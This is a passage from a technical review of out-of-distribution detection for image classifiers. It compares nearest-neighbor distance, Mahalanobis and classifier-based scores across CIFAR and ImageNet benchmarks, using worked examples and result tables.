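The relative distance can miss images that are novel only in directions the classes share, which could matter for far-OOD data. In the example, an image at (3, 100) also has an RMD of −0.9, because the vertical deviation cancels. The correction also helps less once a network's features are specialized for the ID classes. On a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance was better, at 94.4% against 93.1%. Across the twelve transformers of Janiak and colleagues, the two had the same average FPR95, 37.2%, about three points better than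 the neighbor distance. None of these networks used the SupCon loss, so the results do not show how much the relative distance would help SSD+.

### What "distribution-free" means

Sun and colleagues list freedom from distributional assumptions as the first advantage of the neighbor distance. Here that means the score does not describe the ID data by a formula with a fixed number of parameters, such as a mean and a covariance matrix. Statisticians also use "distribution-free" for a stronger property, a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution of the data. Setting the threshold on held-out ID images gives such a guarantee about the share of new ID images that the detector accepts. But this works for any score, including Mahalanobis distance, and it does not limit how many novel images the detector accepts.

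The neighbor distance still needs a suitable metric. It treats all coordinates of the normalized embedding equally, and changing the coordinates changes the result. For example, Sun and colleagues clipped unusually high activations before computing the distance, which lowered FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.5% to 26.5%. The method also needs enough training images near every kind of familiar image, and it applies one threshold everywhere.

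Nearest-neighbor scoring has an advantage on curved clusters because it doesn't assume a cluster's shape. Suppose the training embeddings lie one degree apart along the upper half of a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, and a novel embedding lies inside the curve at (0, 0.5).

| | Training embeddings | Novel embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1.0 or more | about 0.2 |
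| Distance to the 5th neighbor | at most 0.09 | 0.50 |

Suppose the training embeddings form an arc and a novel image falls in the hollow, near the arc's mean. Mahalanobis distance then ranks the novel image as more familiar than every training image, while nearest-neighbor distance easily separates it from them. Normalized embeddings could form such an arc too, because a small patch of a high-dimensional sphere is nearly flat. But a model with several Gaussians could also follow the curve, so the example is an argument against using a single Gaussian, not against parametric models in general.

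Clusters of unequal density cause the opposite result. Suppose that class A has 100 embeddings on a line, spaced 0.01 apart, and class B has 100 embeddings far away, spaced 0.2 apart. With k = 2, nearly all of A's embeddings have a neighbor distance of 0.01 and nearly all of B's have 0.2. To accept 95% of the training data, the detector needs a distance limit of at least 0.2. A novel image 0.15 beyond the end of A has a neighbor distance of 0.16, so the detector accepts it, although the gap is 15 times the normal spacing in A. A limit low enough to reject this image would also reject all of B.

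Fitting a separate Gaussian to each class handles this case, because every training embedding is within 1.72 standard deviations of its own class mean, while the novel image is 2.23 standard deviations from the mean of A. Gaussian scores with one shared covariance have the same difficulty as the neighbor distance. Müller and Hein found that the spread of real ImageNet features differs substantially between classes, and that normalization reduces the problem. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images, the rejected 5% came from 634 classes before normalization and 728 afterwards.

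Correcting for local density does not necessarily help, however. The local outlier factor, which makes this correction, did far worse than the plain neighbor distance on SupCon embeddings of CIFAR-10. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored images by their closeness to a few training images of each class. On an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the AUROC was 73.2% when each class had its own distance scale and 87.1% when all classes shared one. They had only 12 images per class for setting up the score, so the separate scales may have been inaccurate.

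### When classes collapse to points

Tight clusters help both class-mean scores and neighbor-distance scores, so they are more a reason to use contrastive training than to prefer neighbor distances over class means.

The limiting case makes this precise. Suppose that SupCon fully succeeds, so that all training embeddings of class c lie at a single point μ_c. For a new embedding z, every image of the nearest class is then at the same distance, and

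r_k(z) = min over c of ‖z − μ_c‖

for every k up to the number of images in that class. The neighbor distance and the distance to the nearest class mean are now the same score, with the same AUROC and FPR95. Mahalanobis distance with a shared within-class covariance joins them. Its estimated variances are all zero, and the usual fix of adding a small constant to each makes it proportional to the squared distance to the nearest mean.

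Real classes keep some spread, but when it is small, the neighbor distance r_k(z) stays close to the distance from z to the nearest class mean. Suppose every training embedding is within ρ of its class mean, k is no larger than the smallest class, and z is at distance d from the nearest mean. All images of the nearest class are then within d + ρ of z, and no training image is closer than d − ρ, so r_k(z) lies between d − ρ and d + ρ. The two scores can therefore order a pair of test images differently only if the images' distances to their nearest means differ by at most 2ρ. With ρ = 0.1, images at distances 0.5 and 0.8 always keep their order.

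The neighbor distance should therefore lose its advantage over class-mean scores as training tightens the classes. Sun and colleagues' results are compatible with this. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the neighbor distance's lead over the Gaussian score is about nine points of FPR95 on cross-entropy features and five on SupCon features. On ImageNet, the lead falls from about 33 points to 25. But SupCon training also lasted longer, and the Gaussian detectors differed, so the smaller leads may have other causes.

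Wang and Xiao provide more recent evidence, although from a network trained with cross-entropy. They prove a bound on how much a class's score changes when its sample images are replaced by their average direction. The bound depends on how far the images lie from that average and is zero when they coincide with it. On their ImageNet validation data, the bound was too loose to guarantee the order of even one pair of images. The replacement nevertheless raised detection AUROC from 87.1% to 90.2%, probably because averaging removes features peculiar to individual images. They used only five images per class, so a neighbor search over the full training set might have done better.

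Recent contrastive methods still use Gaussian scores. Peng and colleagues train with several prototypes per class, which are learned reference points that attract the images of that class, because a single prototype represents varied classes poorly. At test time, however, they use one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix. On CIFAR-100, this Mahalanobis score gave an average FPR95 of 30.1%, about half that of KNN+. The new training method probably accounts for most of that difference. A more direct test would compare the neighbor distance with the distance to the nearest class mean at successive stages of a single SupCon run.

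## How far the gains hold on ImageNet-scale benchmarks

Mahalanobis distance was a weak baseline on ImageNet in 2022. On the cross-entropy network of Sun and colleagues, even maximum softmax probability beat it by 20 points of FPR95. Scores computed from a classifier's logits are harder to beat, and whether neighbor distance outperforms them depends on the encoder and on how closely the novel images resemble ImageNet's classes.

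### The 2022 results by test set

One of the better classifier scores at the time was the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits:

E(x) = log Σ_c exp(logit_c(x)).

A higher energy score means a more familiar image. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a maximum probability of 94% and an energy score of 4.07. Subtracting 3 from each logit leaves the probability at 94% but lowers the energy score to 1.07.

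KNN+ averaged an AUROC of 90.9% and an FPR95 of 38.5% over the four older test sets. Among the classifier scores, energy had the best AUROC (86.2%) and ODIN the best FPR95 (56.5%). Sun and colleagues computed the classifier scores on the cross-entropy network, while KNN+ used a SupCon encoder that trained for longer, so the methods differ in both encoder and score. They report no logit-based score on a SupCon network.

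When every score uses the cross-entropy network, the neighbor distance has no clear advantage. The table gives FPR95.

| Score | Training loss | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average without Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | Cross-entropy | 59.8% | 68.9% | 78.2% | 10.9% | 68.9% |
| Maximum softmax probability | Cross-entropy | 55.0% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Energy | Cross-entropy | 55.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 60.0% |
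| ODIN | Cross-entropy | 47.7% | 60.2% | 67.9% | 50.2% | 58.6% |
| KNN+ | SupCon | 30.2% | 49.0% | 59.2% | 15.6% | 46.1% |

KNN has the lowest average FPR95 over all four test sets on the cross-entropy network (54.7%), but only because of Textures. On the other three sets, it does slightly worse than maximum softmax probability. KNN's average AUROC (84.4%) is lower than energy's even with Textures included.

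Training the encoder with SupCon lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbor distance by 19 to 30 points on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. The score alone would not have supported the 2022 case for nearest neighbors on ImageNet, which depends mainly on the SupCon encoder.

### ImageNet objects in the older test sets

Every score does badly on SUN and Places, and mislabeled images may be part of the reason. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found that in some of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half the images contain an object from an ImageNet class. The benchmark counts an error when a detector correctly accepts such an image.

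The size of the distortion is easy to estimate. Suppose a share c of the OOD images really show ImageNet objects and score like ordinary ID images. A perfect detector would then have

AUROC = 1 − c/2 and FPR95 = 0.95c.

When c is 20%, the best possible AUROC is 90% and the best FPR95 is 19%; when c is 50%, they are 75% and 47.5%. Contamination can also change the ranking of detectors. A detector that responds to scenery may flag a beach photograph with a dog in it as novel, and the benchmark will count that as correct even though dogs are a known class.

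Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement and checked each image for ImageNet objects. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that NINCO has 64 classes and describes them as visually similar to ImageNet's. The test sets used with CIFAR also have overlapping classes, though on a smaller scale. For OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with CIFAR classes.

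### The neighbor distance in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 compares about 40 methods under the same conditions. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues apply the post-hoc scores to a pretrained ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy. They test on 45,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and use the other 5,000, along with 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, to choose settings such as k. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset with the same OOD test sets, they train their own ResNet-18.

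ASH, one of the competing methods, removes a large share of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest before the network computes its logits. The table gives AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD data.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
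| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, KNN has the best near-OOD result of the post-hoc scores. On the full ImageNet, it ranks 15th of 19 on near-OOD data and 7th on far-OOD data. ASH ranks near the bottom on CIFAR-10 but first on ImageNet.

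On near-OOD data, KNN is 2.6 points ahead of maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, but 1.8 points behind on ImageNet-200 and 4.9 behind on ImageNet. The larger number of classes could explain the decline, but so could the change from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 with a different training history.

The choice of k may account for some of the deficit. It was tuned on images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies a far-OOD test set, so the tuning probably favors values that work for far-OOD data. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) repeated the ImageNet test with 18 detectors. Their results for maximum softmax probability match those of Zhang and colleagues exactly, which suggests that they used the same network and images. Their KNN results are almost the same on far-OOD data (90.3%) but 2.5 points lower on near-OOD data (68.6%), perhaps because they used a different k.

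Shin and Kim also tested two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table gives near-OOD AUROC first and far-OOD AUROC second.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 68.6% / 90.3% | 73.9% / 90.7% | 71.4% / 89.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% / 85.2% | 73.5% / 86.0% | 76.8% / 86.3% |
| Energy | 75.9% / 89.5% | 62.4% / 79.0% | 73.2% / 81.3% |
| ASH | 78.2% / 95.7% | 53.2% / 51.6% | 46.5% / 44.6% |

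ASH is no better than guessing on the transformers, while KNN's far-OOD results hardly change, so KNN is a safer choice than ASH when the score must be chosen before the network is known. On near-OOD data, however, KNN is the best score in the table only on ViT-B/16, where it slightly outperforms maximum softmax probability.

Zhang and colleagues also tested full-spectrum detection, a harder version of the benchmark that adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the ID test data. A good detector should accept these images. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10% for most methods, because the detectors tend to treat an unusual picture of a known object as novel. Rainey and colleagues saw the same behavior when they used neighbor distance on radar images.

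Sun and colleagues found that searching the full training set added about three milliseconds per image, but Zhang and colleagues list KNN among the methods that can slow inference by orders of magnitude. Different hardware or search code could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues add that storing features of the training images makes a detector vulnerable to privacy attacks.

### Contrastive training in the same benchmark

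The KNN results in OpenOOD come from networks trained with cross-entropy, so they don't measure KNN+'s performance. The most similar method in the comparison is CIDER (Ming et al., 2023), which trains an encoder contrastively and scores images by neighbor distance.

CIDER gives each class c a prototype μ_c on the unit sphere. Its first loss pulls every training embedding u toward the prototype of its own class y:

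L_comp = average over images of −log [ exp(u·μ_y / τ) / Σ_j exp(u·μ_j / τ) ].

The second pushes the C prototypes apart:

L_dis = average over classes c of log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠c} exp(μ_c·μ_j / τ) ].

Together they aim directly for the arrangement that minimizes the SupCon loss in theory, with compact classes that are far from one another.

On ImageNet, CIDER has an AUROC of 69.0% on near-OOD data, two points below KNN on the ordinary network, and 92.2% on far-OOD data, two points above it. On ImageNet-200, CIDER trails KNN by one point on near-OOD data and 2.5 points on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-10, the two are level on near-OOD data and CIDER leads by 1.8 points on far-OOD data. CIDER should have gained more than this if compact, well-separated classes were the main requirement for neighbor distance to work well.

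The ImageNet result may understate what the method can do. Where no official checkpoint was available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the cross-entropy network for 30 epochs, far fewer than the 700 epochs of SupCon training used for KNN+. They suggest that training methods in general may need larger models or longer training to improve results at this scale.

Another contrastive method, NPOS, uses nearest neighbors to create artificial outliers for training. It has the highest far-OOD AUROC in the main ImageNet-200 comparison (94.5%), but its near-OOD AUROC is only 79.4%. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run it on the full ImageNet.

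Changing the training images helped more reliably. AugMix, which blends each image with altered copies of itself, raised ASH's near-OOD score from 78.2% to 82.2% when the model was trained with a cross-entropy loss. This was the best near-OOD result Zhang and colleagues found.

### One architecture, 56 training methods

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, examined the effect of training more systematically. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each. Their eight test sets fall into four categories: near-OOD, far-OOD, "extreme" (handwritten digits and pictures of clothing) and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a failed sensor. They tuned each detector's settings separately for each network, including the k used in the neighbor distance.

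One group of seven networks learned by contrastive or other self-supervised methods and then received a classification layer trained with labels. The table shows averages over all 21 detectors and eight test sets. Krumpl and colleagues took the network in the first row from a series of adversarial training runs. It was trained with the attack strength set to zero, which amounts to ordinary training.

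| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 88.9% | 42.3% |
| SimCLRv2 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 41.8% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 87.5% | 40.2% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.6% | 85.6% | 49.8% |
| MoCo v3, 300 epochs | 72.8% | 85.3% | 50.6% |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 69.0% | 84.1% | 50.3% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| SupCon | 77.4% | 79.0% | 63.4% |

None of the seven methods reaches the AUROC of ordinary training, although SimCLRv2 and DINO have a slightly better FPR95. SupCon is the most accurate classifier in the table but by far the worst at detection.

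This doesn't refute the KNN+ result, because only one of the 21 detectors is the neighbor distance. Many of the others use logits or activation patterns that a SupCon network, with its classification layer added afterwards, may not have. But SupCon's results vary less than the other networks' results, with a standard deviation of about six points compared with ten for ordinary training, so there is little room for many combinations to do much better than the average.

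In an analysis of variance by Krumpl and colleagues, the category of OOD data explains 34% of the variation in AUROC, the combination of network and detector 21%, the network alone 10%, and the detector alone 7%. When they left out the near-OOD data, on which nearly all detectors struggle, the share of the combination rose to about a third. Most detectors are tested on one network, so their results show only how well they work with that network.

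More accurate classifiers are not generally better for detection. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38 for networks up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (76.2%) and −0.08 for more accurate ones. Modern training recipes blend images and regularize heavily, which raises accuracy but compresses the features. ReAct, a detector that clips high activations, had an FPR95 on iNaturalist of 16.8% with the baseline network and 88.6% with the network from the torchvision library's newer recipe.

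The neighbor distance is less affected by such changes. Krumpl and colleagues recommend it, along with relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, for networks with advanced training or strong regularization. GRAM compares statistics from several layers of the network with those of the training data. It had the second-best average rank over the 56 networks, behind SCALE, which reshapes activations much as ASH does. KNN's average AUROC was 87.9%. In a smaller test with four vision transformers, the distance-based detectors were again more stable.

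### The missing result for KNN+ on near-OOD data

No one appears to have published a score for SupCon with the neighbor distance on SSB-hard or NINCO alone. Krumpl and colleagues tested the combination, but they show the result only as a point in a plot of averages over all eight test sets.

The best available figure comes from Müller and Hein, whose SupCon ResNet-50 had an average FPR95 of 47.0% over the five OpenOOD test sets. If their network did as well on iNaturalist and Textures as the one Sun and colleagues trained, its FPR95 on the other three sets (SSB-hard, NINCO and OpenImage-O) would average about 63%, so KNN+ would wrongly accept most of the images in them.

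Whether this beats cross-entropy depends on the comparison network. The neighbor distance did almost 21 points worse on the ordinary ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested than on SupCon. That network's accuracy matches the newer torchvision recipe, which has one of the lowest average AUROCs (74.3%) in the study by Krumpl and colleagues. On the older ResNet-50, Shin and Kim measured an FPR95 of about 50% for the neighbor distance over the same five test sets, only three points worse than SupCon. They used OpenOOD, which defines FPR95 with OOD images as the positive class, so the three-point gap is rough at best. Still, it suggests that the large improvement from SupCon in 2022 may mostly disappear on these test sets.

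### Why near-OOD images are harder for neighbor distances

With Shin and Kim's ResNet-50, KNN's AUROC is 97.5% on Textures, 77.7% on NINCO and 59.5% on SSB-hard. SSB-hard takes its classes from the larger collection that includes ImageNet, so its photographs differ from the training images mainly in the object they show.

The difficulty arises partly because the neighbor distance ignores class labels. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dogs, so a photograph of an unfamiliar breed may land between several of them, surrounded by many training images.

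To compare this with a classifier, suppose that three classes collapse to points on the unit circle, with A at 0 degrees, B at 20 and C at 120. The classifier's logit for each class is 20 times the cosine of the angle between the image and that class's point.

| Image | Position | Distance to nearest class | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but familiar image of class C | 105° | 0.26 | over 99.9% |
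| Near-OOD image between A and B | 10° | 0.17 | 50% |
| Far-OOD image | 210° | 1.41 | over 99.9% |

The neighbor distance easily detects the far-OOD image but ranks the near-OOD image as the most familiar of the three images. The softmax detects the near-OOD image, because it splits the probability between A and B, but misses the far-OOD image. It assigns that image to C with full confidence because the image is closer to C than to A or B, even though it is far from all three classes.

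In OpenOOD's ImageNet results, KNN again beats maximum softmax probability on far-OOD data but trails it on near-OOD data. Krumpl and colleagues provide more direct evidence by measuring how well each score separates correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones, a task that requires detecting uncertainty between known classes. Maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 84.8%, and KNN only 63.2%.

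The drawback of this sensitivity is that the classifier also assigns low confidence to difficult images of known classes. Its AUROC for telling ID from OOD images was 90.7% when it had classified the ID images correctly, but 67.7% when it had misclassified them. For KNN, the two figures were 89.1% and 84.0%.

Doubt between classes can't be the whole explanation, though, because energy also beats KNN on near-OOD data with the ResNet-50. Energy doesn't measure this doubt, since a tie between two high logits gives a high energy score. Shin and Kim argue that the difference lies in which features an image activates. According to them, far-OOD images mostly fail to activate the features typical of the class that the network assigns to them, and any overall measure of atypicality detects this. They say near-OOD images activate those features almost as ID images do, and differ only in finer details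 that vary from class to class.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) similarly argues that detecting something completely unfamiliar is a different problem from deciding how much deviation a known class allows. It finds that scores such as relative Mahalanobis distance, which unlike the neighbor distance have separate statistics for each class, tend to have an advantage on SSB-hard and NINCO.

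### Clipping the activations

Researchers have tried to improve the neighbor distance by changing the features or by adding information from the classifier. ReAct changes the features by capping each value at a limit, usually a high percentile of the values seen on ID images. Its rationale is that novel images often produce extreme values in a few features.

On the four older ImageNet test sets, clipping lowered KNN+'s FPR95 by 12 points and raised its AUROC from 90.9% to 93.8%. Sun and colleagues don't explain how clipping helps a distance between normalized embeddings, but a made-up example shows one way it could. Suppose a training image has features (6, 3, 3, 0), a familiar test image (7, 3, 2, 1) and a novel one (12, 0, 0, 3). The large first value dominates the direction of all three. After normalization, the familiar image is 0.21 from the training image and the novel one 0.65. Clipping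 at 3 before normalizing changes these distances to 0.27 and 1.09, because the other three features now count for more.

Clipping is less promising for near-OOD data. Combined with the energy score on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, it raised far-OOD AUROC by 4.2 points but near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5. Sun and colleagues did not test clipping with KNN+ on any of the near-OOD sets for ImageNet. ReAct's performance also collapsed under the newer training recipe, and distances computed from clipped features may likewise depend on how the network was trained.

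### Adding information from the classifier

Nearest neighbor guidance, or NNGuide, combines both kinds of evidence in one score. Park, Jung and Teoh introduced it in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). It multiplies a classifier score, normally energy, by a guidance term G:

S(x) = E(x) · G(x), where G(x) = average of the k largest values of E(x_i) cos(z, z_i).

Here z is the new image's embedding, and z_i is the embedding of the stored training image x_i. Weighting each similarity by E(x_i) gives more influence to training images that the classifier scores as typical.

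Suppose that all the stored images have an energy score of 15:

| Image | Energy | Similarity to neighbors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 15 | 0.8 | 180 |
| Near-OOD | 10 | 0.8 | 120 |
| Far-OOD, with a confident classifier | 16 | 0.3 | 72 |

Energy alone would miss the far-OOD image, and similarity alone would miss the near-OOD one. The product of the two detects both, as long as the classifier's logits are lower for the near-OOD image. CSI's contrastive score multiplies similarity by the embedding's length instead of by energy.

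NNGuide ranked among the best detectors across the 56 networks in Krumpl and colleagues' study. It barely separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones, so its success does not come from detecting uncertainty between classes.

Shin and Kim add a class-specific signal instead, designed for near-OOD data. Their method, PLUS, works in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the normalized ID features. This network describes each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.
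2. For each class, select the 16 directions that its training images activate most, and compute the mean and covariance of the class within them.
3. For a new image, take the class that the network predicts and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to that class's mean within its 16 directions.
4. Put this distance and an existing novelty score on the same scale, using correctly classified ID images, and add them with weights of 0.5 and 1.

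Sixteen directions are few enough to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each ImageNet class. The signal improved near-OOD AUROC for all 18 detectors on all seven networks. For KNN on the ResNet-50, it raised AUROC from 68.6% to 75.3% on near-OOD data and from 90.3% to 94.1% on far-OOD data. The improved KNN was still slightly worse on near-OOD data than maximum softmax probability alone (76.0%).

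The gain depends on both the choice of directions and a separate covariance matrix for each class. Sixteen random directions gave no near-OOD improvement over normalized Mahalanobis distance, and on the ResNet-50 a covariance matrix shared by all classes recovered almost none of the gain. A Gaussian model of each class, which Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid, supplies much of what the neighbor distance lacks if it covers only a few well-chosen directions.

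Near-OOD detection on ImageNet has improved slowly. In November 2026, adding PLUS raised ASH from 78.2% to 81.3% on the standard ResNet-50. That is still just below the 82.2% that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 for ASH on a network trained with AugMix.

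## Nearest neighbors on pretrained features

CSI and KNN+ both train an encoder on the ID data. An alternative is to skip that step and measure neighbor distances between embeddings from a network pretrained on a large, general image collection. As early as 2020, this worked about as well as contrastive training when there was a single known class, but early results with several known classes were worse.

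### Detection without training

Bergman and colleagues' method, DN2 (deep nearest neighbors), runs the ID images through a ResNet trained to classify ImageNet and stores the embeddings. It scores a new image by the average squared distance from its embedding to the nearest stored ones. Using two neighbors usually worked best. The table gives one-class AUROC for DN2 and for a detector that learns to predict rotations and sideways shifts of the ID images.

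| ID data | Rotation and movement | DN2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 88.5% | 97.5% |
| Flowers | 65.9% | 93.9% |
| Birds | 64.4% | 95.2% |
| Aerial photographs | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| Microscope images | 60.5% | 82.9% |

About two thirds of the lead on CIFAR-10 comes from one class, airplanes. The larger gaps partly reflect conditions that were difficult for the other detector. The flower dataset has only ten training images per class, and aerial and microscope images have no natural upright position. Still, ImageNet features were also useful for the aerial and microscope images, which look quite unlike those in ImageNet.

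CSI overtook DN2 on CIFAR-10 within months, with an AUROC of 94.3%. Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, then raised DN2's AUROC from 92.5% to 95.8% by comparing embeddings by angle instead of raw distance, so a detector with no training on the ID data did better than CSI. The detector used a much larger network, a ResNet-152, but CSI gained nothing from larger networks in their tests.

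Sun and colleagues' claim to the first study of neighbor distance for OOD detection depends on treating DN2 as a one-class method, but Bergman and colleagues had already tested it on normal data made up of several classes. In that setting, which Yang and colleagues call multi-class novelty detection, DN2 reached 71.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.7% for a detector based on geometric transformations. Sun and colleagues mainly added encoders trained on labeled ID data and tests with all of ImageNet as ID data.

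### Why contrastive fine-tuning can damage the features

Reiss and Hoshen found that fine-tuning pretrained weights with a contrastive loss on the ID images quickly made one-class detection worse. Images of a single class already lie close together in the pretrained embedding space, and the loss spreads them over the whole sphere. During training, different images became less similar, as intended, but two views of the same image did not become more similar.

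Their mean-shifted contrastive loss measures angles from the center of the data instead of from the origin. Let u be a normalized embedding and c the average normalized embedding of the training images before fine-tuning. For view i and its partner j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(cos(u_i − c, u_j − c) / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(cos(u_i − c, u_k − c) / τ) ].

For example, suppose any two different training images have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and two views of the same image have 0.95. The center then has a squared length of about 0.8, and its dot product with every embedding is also about 0.8. After the center is subtracted, the embeddings of two different images have a dot product of 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 0, so they are perpendicular. The table uses Reiss and Hoshen's temperature (0.25) and batch size (64 images).

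| | Ordinary loss | Mean-shifted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, two views of one image | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Cosine, different images | 0.80 | 0 |
| Loss at the start | 4.25 | 1.98 |
| Loss if the two views coincided | 4.05 | 1.20 |
| Loss if different images were perpendicular | 1.34 | 1.98 (they already are) |

Spreading the images out can lower the ordinary contrastive loss by 2.9, while bringing the views of each image together can lower it by only 0.2, so training mostly destroys the compact cluster that made detection easy. Under the mean-shifted loss, the images are already spread out around the center, so most of the possible improvement comes from matching the views.

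Fine-tuning with this loss raised one-class AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 97.2% for the ResNet-152 and from 95.7% to 98.6% for a vision transformer. With a ResNet-18, the network that CSI uses, it reached 94.8%, only half a point above CSI. The advantage of pretraining was much clearer with only 200 training images, where the mean-shifted method reached 96.5% and CSI 81.3%.

The loss doesn't help a network that starts from random weights, because the initial center then carries no useful information. CSI fell from 94.3% to 89.5% when Reiss and Hoshen started it from ImageNet weights. According to them, a pretrained network also predicts the rotation of novel images well, which removes the difference that CSI's rotation classifier relies on.

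### Several classes without labels

One-class tests favor pretrained features because a single class forms one compact cluster. Reiss and Hoshen also ran a test with nine CIFAR-10 classes as known and the tenth as novel. The angular version of DN2 fell to 80.4%, while CSI scored 79.0% and the mean-shifted method scored 85.3%.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) first cluster the ID images with SCAN, an algorithm that starts from SimCLR features and learns to put neighboring images in the same cluster. They then fine-tune a separate pretrained network for five epochs to predict each image's cluster, as if the clusters were class labels. Because fine-tuning can make the network forget what it learned in pretraining, they average its weights over the five epochs. They score a test image by its distance to the nearest training image.

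| Method | Network | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | ResNet-18 | 89.2% |
| DN2, angular | ResNet-152 | 86.5% |
| Mean-shifted loss | ResNet-152 | 90.0% |
| Cluster labels | ResNet-152 | 93.3% |
| Cluster labels | Vision transformer | 96.7% |

Here contrastive training from scratch beat unadapted pretrained features, even though it used a smaller network. Once adapted, the pretrained features did better. A similar method with true class labels had reached 98.4%, so the clusters gave much of the benefit of labels. Fine-tuning with SCAN's objective scored only 89.3%, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to forgetting.

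With the 30 classes of ImageNet-30 as ID data, they used an encoder from CLIP, a model trained contrastively to match images with their captions. Before fine-tuning, neighbor distance in the encoder's features beat CSI on five of seven test sets, including scenes, where it led by 18 points (96.7% against 78.3%). It did worse than CSI on dog breeds (94.2% against 97.1%) and flowers. Fine-tuning on the cluster labels improved six of the seven results.

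### CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. DINO needs no text or labels and trains a network to agree with a slowly changing copy of itself across different views of an image. Its successor, DINOv2, was trained on 142 million images and also learns to fill in masked parts of them. With these encoders, much of the representation learning is done before the novelty detector is trained.

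Zhang and colleagues added CLIP and DINOv2 to OpenOOD and compared both with a supervised ImageNet classifier of the same architecture, ViT-Base. CLIP classified images by comparing them with the class names, and DINOv2 received a linear classification layer trained on ImageNet. DINOv2 detected novel images better than the supervised network in every case. CLIP did much better than the supervised network on far-OOD data, but its near-OOD results were mixed. They scored novelty by the maximum softmax probability and the largest logit, so these tests are evidence for the features but not for neighbor distances.

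Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, tested neighbor distances directly. They used datasets of textures, aerial views, scenes, car models and common objects in several visual styles, and randomly split each dataset's classes into known and novel. Yang, Yu and Desell later recommended this kind of test. The table gives the average AUROC for distance scores in their main comparison.

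| Encoder | Pretraining data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ImageNet | 53.3% |
| SupCon | ImageNet | 59.2% |
| CSI | ImageNet | 64.3% |
| Cross-entropy, normalized | ImageNet | 72.0% |
| DINO | ImageNet | 73.0% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 79.8% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the ID data | 142 million images | 88.6% |

SupCon's poor result is surprising because it did well with ImageNet as ID data. It forms tight clusters for ImageNet's own classes, which helps in that setting, but the encoder may not learn to separate two kinds of gravel or two car models. This can't be the only reason, because SimCLR trains without class labels and did even worse.

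With DINOv2, the distance to the nearest class mean did almost as well as the neighbor distance (79.0%), and ten cluster centers per class did slightly better (81.5%). A detector that uses these features does not seem to need the full set of training images.

Fine-tuning gained almost nine points on this benchmark, so training on the ID data still helps when known and novel images come from the same source. The results were mixed when the ID training images had a different visual style from the test images, such as drawings instead of photographs. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on several styles raised AUROC from 71.3% to 74.8%, but FPR95 also rose, from 80.8% to 83.2%. Comparing CLIP's image embeddings with the names of the known classes gave a higher AUROC (81.7%) than DINOv2 with or without fine-tuning, since a class name is the same for a drawing and a photograph. Averaging the weights of the original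 and fine-tuned DINOv2 networks raised AUROC to 78.6% in this setting and to 89.1% when known and novel images came from the same source.

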